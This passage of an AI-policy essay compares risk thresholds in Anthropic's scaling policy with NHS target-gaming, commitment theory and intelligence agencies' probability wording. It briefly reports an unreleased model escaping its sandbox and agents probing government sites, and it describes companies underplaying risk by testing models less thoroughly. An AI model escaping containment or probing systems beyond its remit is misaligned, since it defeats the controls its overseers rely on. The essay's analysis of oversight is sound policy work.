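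Habryka nevertheless considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He and Karnofsky therefore agree that it would have been wrong for Anthropic to keep its promise regardless of the consequences, but they disagree about what the company owes the people who believed the promise. Mowshowitz argues that breaking the promise makes future cooperation harder, both between AI companies and with governments, even if it was the right decision.

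Chris Painter of METR raised a different objection. He warned that without a threshold that halts development, danger might rise so gradually that there is never a moment when everyone notices something has changed.

### Were numbers the problem?

Karnofsky was troubled by two thresholds, neither of which was a limit on probability. One concerned a model that could "substantially uplift" a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. The other concerned a model that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This second threshold had a rough number attached, but it depended partly on Anthropic's own projections. A word like "substantially" leaves plenty of room for pressure to influence judgement, because someone who wants to avoid a pause can decide that a model's help is not quite "substantial" without changing any test results.

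The pressure was so strong because of the consequences of crossing the threshold. Companies have been willing to say that a model had reached a threshold, or to act as though it had, when the consequences were bearable. Anthropic introduced its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. OpenAI placed its Astra model in its most dangerous category for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards rather than an indefinite halt. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met.

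These cases fit Karnofsky's account, but there are only three of them. Models had also become much more capable by late 2026, so Anthropic might have made the same declaration under the old policy.

Graduated consequences would reduce the temptation to understate risk. Suppose a company could honestly defend any estimate between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year, and its limit is 1 in 10,000. If exceeding the limit means a halt that costs $20 billion, choosing an estimate from the safer end of the range saves $20 billion. Suppose instead that exceeding the limit only means restricting the release to trusted customers, at a cost of $500 million, and a halt comes at 1 in 1,000. The same choice then saves one-fortieth as much. The drawback is that a company could move from one step to the next without stopping, as Painter feared.

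### Hospital targets in England

The English National Health Service offers better evidence than AI policy on how managers respond to numerical targets and severe penalties. From 2001 the government gave hospitals between zero and three stars, based mainly on whether they met a few key targets. Twelve hospitals received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

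In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared the reported results with audits, surveys and inspections. Reported performance improved a great deal, but some of those reporting it were cheating.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming or error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments should deal with patients within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004–05 hospitals reported 96% within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients agreed |
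| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services went from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" some response times |
| No patient should wait longer than a set maximum for planned treatment | Very long waits fell sharply | Auditors checked 41 hospital trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three |

The ambulance records show how inspectors can detect cheating. Without it, the number of calls should change smoothly from one minute of response time to the next. But some services reported many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. The target also relied on a category defined in words. Services had to decide which calls were "life-threatening", and the share they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

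Managers could also meet a target honestly and do harm elsewhere. An eye hospital in Bristol cut waits for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite evidence given to a parliamentary committee that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because the government had not systematically checked.

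Scotland is a useful comparison because it had a similar health service but weaker targets and no comparable threat to managers' jobs. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the shares of people on each country's waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England. To take invented figures, if the share waiting over six months fell by 15 percentage points in England and by 2 in Scotland, the estimated effect of the English policy would be a fall of 13 points. This removes the effect of anything that changed waits equally in both countries, but not of other changes that affected only one.

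Propper and her colleagues found that the English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland. They found a reduction in both the published and unpublished figures, though its size differed. In a follow-up study in 2010, they found little evidence that English hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) studied the four-hour emergency target. They used the unusual number of patients who left just before the deadline to estimate how long people would have waited without it. The target distorted some medical decisions, as doctors admitted more people to hospital to meet the deadline, but it also cut affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes and their death rate by 14%.

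### When does Goodhart's law bite?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The English targets suggest that this is too sweeping. The law applies most strongly when people can improve the measure without improving what it stands for, and when they keep the records themselves. Patients wanted shorter waits, so managers who could not easily cheat had to do something useful to meet the target. The worst damage occurred where the target left out something important, such as follow-up appointments.

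A score on an AI capability test is easy to manipulate in this way. A company that wants its model to stay below a threshold can test it less thoroughly, so that it looks safer without being safer. Honestly meeting a limit on the probability of catastrophe would be worth more than staying below a test threshold, but a company can lower its estimate of that probability by changing an assumption about how many attackers there are or how often safeguards fail.

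Inspectors could check thousands of ambulance records for suspicious patterns, and researchers could ask patients how long they had waited. No such records exist for catastrophes, so a risk limit is more vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a waiting-time target if the company makes its own estimate. A promise to keep risk "low" is at least as vulnerable, and an auditor has less to check when a company interprets "low" loosely than when it has to publish its assumptions. The obvious precaution is to have the estimate made by people who gain nothing from a release.

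### Making a promise hard to break

Flexibility also has a drawback, because a promise that is easy to break may not influence anyone. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how people can gain by giving up options. In one example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

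Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government can do worse if it is free to choose the best action at each moment. Suppose it announces it will not build dams to protect a flood plain, hoping that nobody will live there. People expect the government to find dams worthwhile once there are houses to protect, so they build there anyway. A law that ruled out the dams would have kept people away. Kydland and Prescott therefore suggested that economic policy rules take effect only after a two-year delay, which would make it almost impossible to change them for short-term reasons.

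An AI company that promises to pause at a threshold has a similar problem. The promise helps it recruit cautious scientists and reassure governments long before it reaches the threshold. Once it gets there, it has already had those benefits, and pausing would mainly harm it. Outsiders who foresee this will believe the promise only if breaking it would harm the company more than keeping it, or if somebody else has to agree to any change to it.

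Anthropic's safeguards against weakening its own policy are modest. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give notice earlier. The company could make its limits more credible by giving the Trust a veto over any loosening, or by applying stricter limits at once but delaying looser ones for six months, since two years would be too long for a technology that changes this fast.

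Companies have also held back when no specific promise required it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described a further pause as the company's second in three months.

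Anthropic followed on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay was to last six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but outsiders have no way to tell what would satisfy him.

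Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so restraint did not obviously hurt the company. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and seriously hurt itself by doing so. This six-week pause hardly tests whether it would. Karnofsky had worried about a pause that might last for years while rivals carried on.

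## How did intelligence agencies come to attach numbers to their words?

American intelligence officers began arguing in the early 1950s about whether to put numbers on their judgements, and AI companies now raise several of the same objections. The argument concerns estimative language, words such as "likely" or "remote" that convey a probability. British and American agencies eventually agreed on a percentage range for each of the main words, but their analysts still mostly write the words.

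### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin three years earlier. The agencies concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent, a former history professor, sat on the CIA board that had worked on the text. He wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds.

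Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The disagreement shook him more than the State Department's misreading, because these people had discussed the sentence together and thought they agreed. It was the board's 29th estimate, and he began to wonder whether they had really agreed on the earlier ones.

No attack came in 1951, but that doesn't show who was right, since even the member who gave odds of 80 to 20 saw a 20% chance of no attack. Still, whether the board meant 20% or 80% mattered a great deal to anyone planning for a war.

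Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, and readers would have missed them. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five grades. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. The board's private odds ran from "probably not" to "probable" on this scale, so a single phrase had covered three grades.

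They kept the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Kent's example was a ten-horse race in which any horse might possibly win, "even the one with three legs". A gambler learns nothing about the odds from hearing that this horse's victory is possible, and calling it a "serious" possibility suggests odds without specifying them.

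### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who wanted fixed meanings "mathematicians" and those who resisted "poets", and admitted that he meant "poets" as mild disapproval. The poets thought anyone writing about an uncertain future could convey only a general sense of it. One of them told Kent he was not a mathematician but more like a sociologist who uses artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

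The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent answered that "may well" still suggests odds, so a writer who uses it hints at a judgement he could not defend if he stated it.

He also accepted their point that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that a carefully chosen word is wasted on someone who has never looked at the table. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

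Kent also saw a problem with describing unlikely but serious events. On his table, "improbable" is the correct word for a 30% chance, but it sounds far too dismissive when the event would be a disaster. His only remedy was to use a few more words to describe the danger.

The table also failed for practical reasons. Some senior people never found out what it was for, and many others laughed at it. Foster, Kent's only firm ally, left early. Forbidden synonyms kept appearing in the estimates, including "we believe", which Kent remembered the director of central intelligence adding himself. No drafter was going to tell the director he couldn't use it. Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate and tried to persuade his colleagues one at a time. The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay says that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

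Kent also described customers who demanded estimates that were impossible to make, such as the number and type of China's long-range missiles several years ahead, and who threatened to ask someone less qualified if the CIA refused. The estimators gave in, but called the results assumptions for planning rather than estimates. They printed a red warning over one set of tables in case the figures became separated from the caveats. They would have recognized the Frontier Model Forum's view that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, but their customers had decisions to make and would not accept that as a final answer.

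### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and gave it a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), General David Gray, who led the review, meant about a 30 percent chance. President Kennedy approved the operation, and Castro's forces defeated some 1,400 exiles within three days. Gray later believed that his vague wording had helped cause the blunder, and Kennedy resented his advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly.

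This case, which people who favour numbers often cite, is weaker evidence than they suggest. The Chiefs had reviewed a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA later moved it to the Bay of Pigs, so a figure of 30% would have described a different operation. Kennedy might also have accepted a 30% chance, though he would at least have known that his own military thought the plan would probably fail.

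### The Pentagon asks for percentages

In the 1970s the pressure for numbers came from the people who read intelligence reports. James Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces it mostly to the Pentagon and to Andrew Marshall, who led a White House committee that reviewed intelligence for the people who used it. In 1973 Marshall sent the agencies a paper on ways to express uncertainty, most of them numerical. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed".

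Some analysts at the CIA were already experimenting with Bayesian methods of updating probabilities, and in 1975 the agency produced a handbook on them. The handbook reported that it was "relatively easy" to get analysts who were used to words to switch to numbers.

The largest trial took place at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces. The agency had printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates, and one of its directors, General Daniel Graham, had worked under Kent. Another director, General Samuel Wilson, wanted to know why his analysts could not give percentages when weather forecasters could.

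In January 1976 the DIA began adding two ratings to the judgements in some of its reports. A percentage gave the probability that the judgement was right, and a letter from A to C showed the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most respondents liked the percentages, which they felt made briefings more credible, but few liked the letters. From July the agency dropped the letters and put a percentage on every major judgement in its short notices. It continued this until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years more.

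Only 17% of the readers had answered, and those who liked the change may have been more likely to reply. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for numbers. Users seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though people understood the words differently. But a year later, a report by the White House budget office recorded that some Pentagon customers had specifically praised the DIA's figures.

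Marchio found no document explaining why the practice ended. He thinks one of the main causes was that its supporters left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Some participating analysts had warned that a percentage could make a hunch look better supported than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, recalled that analysts were sometimes poorly trained and that nobody consistently tracked whether their judgements came true. Without that record, analysts can't be compared with weather forecasters, who soon find out how often it rained.

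The readers who replied wanted the figures. But the trial did not settle the argument about false precision, because the DIA did not collect the results that would have shown whether the figures were accurate.

Numbers appeared only occasionally after that. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined five grades, from "very low" for less than 10% to "very high" for more than 90%. At least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a review of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 4% expressed uncertainty in numbers, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain the forecast was.

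### After the Iraq estimate

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March, and inspectors found no stockpiles. In 2004 Congress required regular reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed their uncertainty properly. A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that analysts had not adequately explained the basis of their most critical judgements, and it saw a need for "routine analytic practices for quantifying uncertainty".

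Numbers alone would probably not have prevented the mistake. Analysts who were too sure that Iraq had the weapons could have written "95%" as easily as "we judge". Percentages would have helped more afterwards, because a reviewer could have counted how many of the analysts' 95% judgements were wrong.

The agencies first responded by adding an explanatory page to their estimates, headed "What We Mean When We Say". Marchio dates it to 2005, and the public saw it in estimates on Iraq and Iran released in 2007. It arranged seven grades along a line, from "remote" to "almost certainly", but attached no percentages to them. Kristan Wheaton pointed out in *Looking at the Fine Print* that early versions disclaimed any numerical certainty. Readers could tell that "very likely" was stronger than "likely", but not by how much.

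Part of Kent's scheme survived on this page. Analysts were to use "might" when they could not assess how likely something was, as Kent had used "possible". They were to use "we cannot rule out" for unlikely events serious enough to mention.

In the estimates, analysts also rated their confidence as high, moderate or low. This annoyed Jeffrey Lewis (2008), an expert on nuclear weapons policy, who thought readers could still decode the 2007 Iran estimate fairly easily with a chart from 1974. He objected to a statement that the agencies had "low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material for nuclear weapons, and asked how such poor evidence could make anything probable. He suspected that such wording mainly gave officials permission to ignore the estimate.

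The awkward sentence does draw a reasonable distinction between likelihood and confidence. Two analysts might each put the chance of a coup at 70%, one after years of good reporting from inside the army and the other after hearing from a single informant. One more report should hardly change the first analyst's estimate, but it might lower the second's to 30%. They give the same likelihood, and confidence describes how easily it could change. Lewis was right that readers would struggle to understand this from "low confidence" and "probably" in the same sentence.

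The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, urged analysts to attach numerical probabilities whenever they could. It argued that without numbers, analysts could neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor check their accuracy over time.

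### Seven bands in America and Britain

The United States finally adopted percentages in January 2015, when it revised Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven bands and gives each band two interchangeable terms. Analysts across the American agencies must use these terms to express likelihood. The directive discourages them from mixing the two sets of terms in one report. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which addresses Lewis's complaint.

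Britain's Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed its own scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across the government adopted an updated version. Defence Intelligence has used the scale's terms in its public updates on the war in Ukraine. The current version appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

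| Kent's table | Directive 203 | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12%: almost certainly not | 1–5%: almost no chance, remote | Up to about 5%: remote chance |
| – | 5–20%: very unlikely, highly improbable | 10–20%: highly unlikely |
| 20–40%: probably not | 20–45%: unlikely, improbable | 25–35%: unlikely |
| 40–60%: chances about even | 45–55%: roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 40% to just under 50%: realistic possibility |
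| 63–87%: probable | 55–80%: likely, probable | 55–75%: likely or probable |
| – | 80–95%: very likely, highly probable | 80–90%: highly likely |
| 87–99%: almost certain | 95–99%: almost certain, nearly certain | About 95% and above: almost certain |

PHIA explains that British analysts use terms instead of figures such as 55% because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and an exact figure would look too precise. This is the poets' objection, and the yardstick largely meets it by giving each term a range, which readers can look up if they want numbers. Under PHIA's analytical standards, analysts should explain any other wording they use for probability.

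The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50%, or 22%, has no term for it. Dhami made a similar complaint about an earlier British version, which she thought could force analysts to distort their judgements to fit the nearest term. The American bands have no gaps, but they share their edges, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Either arrangement does little harm as long as nothing depends on which side of an edge analysts choose.

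Kent would have disliked the phrase "realistic possibility" because he wanted "possibility" used without adjectives. But if a range is printed beside the phrase, one reader won't take it to mean 20% and another 80%, as long as both look at the range.

Neither scale, as it stands, would be much use for catastrophic AI risk. A chance of 1 in 10,000 falls below the lowest American band. The British scale puts it in the same band, "remote chance", as a chance of 1 in 20, which is 500 times as large. The agencies built these scales for coups, elections and troop movements, where the useful distinctions lie between about 5% and 95%. An AI company would need several more bands at the bottom.

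### Do analysts use the bands?

In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief while Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence, a former American analyst recalls working on thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" but found seven probability bands cumbersome, and the writer remembers debates over whether something was likely or very likely. The writer recommends four wider bands.

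Most of the current bands are wider than the steps of five percentage points the writer describes. Only the two at the ends are that narrow, and "likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points. The claim that analysts rarely use the bands is more worrying, although it is one person's recollection. If an analyst picks "likely" because it sounds right, a reader who consults the table will see a range of 55–80% that the analyst never considered. The table would then make the judgment seem more precise than it was, even though the text contains no numbers.

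The seven bands have not changed since 2015. One later amendment dealt with the office that handles complaints about biased analysis, and another made training in the standards annual. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the acting director of national intelligence removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days from the organisation responsible for the bands. Further cuts could leave fewer people to check whether reports follow the directive.

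### Canada kept the numbers inside the office

A small Canadian unit went further than either country. Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises Canada's government. He gave his analysts a set of terms, each with a number on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. In the internal draft of a report, an analyst who called a war "very unlikely" added "1/10", and one who called an outcome "almost certain" added "9/10". The unit's readers never saw these numbers.

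*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied the reports that the division's 15 analysts produced between March 2005 and December 2011. The division removed the numbers before sending out the finished reports. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, explained in the magazine Policy Options that the numbers still reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean and allowed the division to check its forecasts against events.

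Canadian analysts had been reluctant to use numbers, and Dhami lists three reasons that Barnes observed: they found it hard to calculate a figure for such uncertain events, they worried that figures would mislead readers with false precision, and they feared that managers would use the figures to score their performance. Barnes removed the danger of misleading readers by keeping the numbers internal. He and Mandel did score the forecasts, as the analysts had feared, but the analysts scored well.

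Under this arrangement, readers had to guess what the words meant. In the Canadian division, "almost certain" stood for 90%. Under the American directive, a 90% chance is only "very likely", and "almost certain" starts at 95%. An official who read reports from both countries could easily have taken the same words to mean the same odds.

The Canadian records also show that a number is less useful when the forecast describes the event vaguely. The analysts made 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on another event happening first. They did not assign numbers to 372 of these because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague. For another 381, a fifth of those with numbers, the experts who checked the outcomes could not clearly tell whether the event had happened, usually because the forecast was too loosely worded.

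Few agencies have copied the Canadian practice of scoring forecasts for accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not proactively track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are.

Under the American directive, reviewers judge analysts mainly on how they reached and explained a conclusion (process accountability), rather than on whether they turned out to be right (outcome accountability). The directive does tell analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. But an analyst can satisfy a reviewer by using the right terms and describing the sources well, even if the events rated "likely" happen only a third of the time.

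### Clearer estimates did not bind anyone to act

None of these reforms required anyone to act when a risk reached a given probability. Intelligence analysts try to stay neutral on policy, so they describe the odds and leave the response to elected leaders and their officials. If Kent's board had agreed on 65% in 1951, the State Department would have understood the estimate better, but it could still have armed Yugoslavia, warned Moscow or waited.

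Politicians have occasionally named a probability at which they would act. Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) reports that in November 2001, while discussing the danger that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of it, the government had to respond as though it were certain. American intelligence agencies would now describe a 1% probability as "almost no chance". A nuclear attack would be so destructive that a 1% chance of one may well justify drastic action, so Cheney wasn't making a mistake about probability. But he couldn't have used a table of probability words to choose his threshold, and nobody could have held him to it afterwards.

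AI companies could adopt such a table without accepting any limit on risk. Anthropic's August Risk Report called one form of severe misalignment "very unlikely". Under Directive 203, that phrase would mean a chance of between 5% and 20%, which would alarm most readers, and the company may have meant a far smaller figure. Defining the phrase would easily clear up the confusion, but Anthropic would still be free to release a model whatever the figure was.

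Kent and his poets also had no product at stake when they argued over the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia, so they never faced the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

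## What do experiments show about stating probability in words or in numbers?

Kent and the poets argued from experience, but psychologists have since tested much of what they disagreed about. In experiments, readers often misunderstand probability words even when they can see the definitions with one click, and sorting good forecasts into a few broad categories makes them less accurate. The results mostly contradict the fear that numbers would mislead decision-makers, though some evidence suggests that people become more overconfident when they put numbers on their own judgements. Nearly all of this research concerns probabilities of several per cent or more, and a limit on catastrophic AI risk would probably be far lower.

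### What do readers think the words mean?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, assigns a numerical range to each of its probability terms. For example, "likely" means more than 66% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (2012), David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked them what probability the authors meant.

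Readers who saw only the words gave a best estimate within the official range 21% of the time. Those who also had the panel's table did no better, at 19%, but printing the range beside the word raised the figure to 30%. On average, readers took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, a gap of only ten points. The panel's table may have added to the confusion because its ranges overlap. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including chances above 90%, which the panel also calls "very likely".

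In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence agencies' probability bands, which barely overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, and showed them eight sentences from real intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability it conveyed.

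The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a reader's range and the official range by their combined span. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader took it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges would share 10 points out of a span of 19, an agreement of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
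|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word and a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with the range appearing under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| The word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link helped so little partly because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for only two of the eight sentences on average. An AI company that defined "very unlikely" in an appendix would therefore help few of its readers. Printing the range each time it used the phrase would help much more.

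Participants disagreed more about negative phrases than positive ones. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". AI companies usually want to tell readers that a disaster will not happen, so they need the phrases that people interpret least consistently.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several literature reviews have found that each person tends to use a probability word consistently, but that people differ widely from one another. That would explain why Kent's colleagues could discuss a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning. Other studies have found that one person's reading can also change with the context, including how severe the outcome would be. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean a different probability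 in a sentence about a pandemic than in one about rain.

Most of these participants were members of the public, but professionals have similar problems. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which trained weather forecasters' interpretations varied just as much when the context changed. They also cite a study in which Canadian intelligence analysts' understanding of the terms did not match the official ranges.

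Dhami and Mandel (2021) reviewed this research in *Words or numbers?* and concluded that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers who are weak at math may misunderstand them. But they argue that training can reduce those problems, whereas the words are inherently vague.

### People like to give words and receive numbers

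In *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, Erev and Cohen (1990) asked basketball experts to judge the chances of events in upcoming games, and asked students to bet on those events using the experts' judgements. Most of the experts preferred to express the chances in words, while most of the students preferred to receive them as numbers. Erev and Cohen described this as a "preference paradox".

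In a survey of more than 400 people, Thomas Wallsten, Budescu and two colleagues also found that many people's preference for words or numbers depended on whether they were giving or receiving the information (*Preferences and Reasons for Communicating Probabilistic Information in Verbal or Numerical Terms*, 1993). Respondents who preferred words tended to find them easier and more natural, while those who preferred numbers valued their precision.

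These preferences can change. *Learning to communicate risk information in groups* (Ting and Wallsten, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which forecasters learned to choose whichever format earned their group more money. The Canadian analysts who at first resisted putting numbers in their drafts also got used to it.

If these findings apply to AI safety policies, the companies that write them will prefer words, and the regulators and members of the public who read them will prefer numbers, even if the companies have nothing to hide. However, the experts in the basketball study were not seeking permission to sell anything, so the experiment can't show how much of a company's preference for words comes from a wish to hide something.

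### How much accuracy do words throw away?

Kent's critics thought a precise figure for an uncertain event was bogus. If they were right, rounding forecasts to the nearest broad category should not make them less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers had given percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

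The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. One score reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because an unlikely event may simply have happened, but an average over many questions reveals much more.

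To see what rounding does, suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 2% chance, and one of them happens. The average score is

(49 × 0.02² + 0.98²) ÷ 50 = 0.0196.

Now suppose the forecaster has to choose from seven equal bands. The lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, so a reader who knows only the band would do best to assume its midpoint, about 7%. Replacing each 2% with 7% gives

(49 × 0.07² + 0.93²) ÷ 50 = 0.0221,

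which is 13% worse. With only three equal bands, the midpoint of the lowest is about 17%, and the score more than doubles to 0.041.

Rounding can also improve accuracy. If four of the 50 events had happened, the forecaster's 2% would have been too low, and rounding it to 7% would have improved the score from 0.077 to 0.074. Rounding therefore reduces accuracy only if the forecaster's finer distinctions are informative.

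Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament forecasts in this way and calculated how much worse the scores became, first for all forecasters and then for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official American bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
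| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562% |

The finer distinctions did carry information, so the poets were wrong about false precision, at least for questions like these. But using the official bands made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Those bands are narrow at each end, which preserves most of what a skilled forecaster knows, so they did much better than seven equal bands. The superforecasters' losses look dramatic partly because their errors were so small to begin with that a slight increase is a large percentage. Their median loss with two bands was 142%, far below the average of 562%.

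The heavy losses came from using only two or three categories, and AI safety policies often use no more than that. They classify a risk as "acceptable" or not, and safeguards as having "sufficiently minimized" it or not. A company may have good reasons to make its final decision a yes or no, but if it also reports its risk estimate that way, readers don't learn most of what its experts know.

The researchers rounded the forecasts themselves, and none of the forecasters had to use words. The calculation also assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its range. Because readers interpret these words so differently, using them without their ranges would probably lose more information than the table indicates.

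The study also suggests that people don't have to be "mathematicians" to work with numbers. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability or worked in teams could make finer distinctions than others, but education and scores on a numeracy test made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. An AI company could probably train its existing staff to give useful percentages for questions such as whether a model will pass a certain test within three months.

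The tournament is less useful for questions about catastrophe, because forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and every question needed an outcome that judges could determine. If a company estimates the risk of an engineered pandemic, centuries may pass before anyone can score the estimate.

### Do numbers make people overconfident?

Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian intelligence reports is the best evidence that professionals can attach useful numbers to real judgements. They compared 1,514 forecasts from the reports with what happened and found that the analysts were good at telling which events would occur and which wouldn't. The forecasts that were off were mainly underconfident. Events the analysts considered probable happened more often than they had estimated, and events they considered improbable happened less often. Underconfidence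 was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy.

The study had no comparison group of analysts who used only words, so it does not show that the numbers made the forecasts better. It also covered only one small unit, whose head cared a lot about accuracy.

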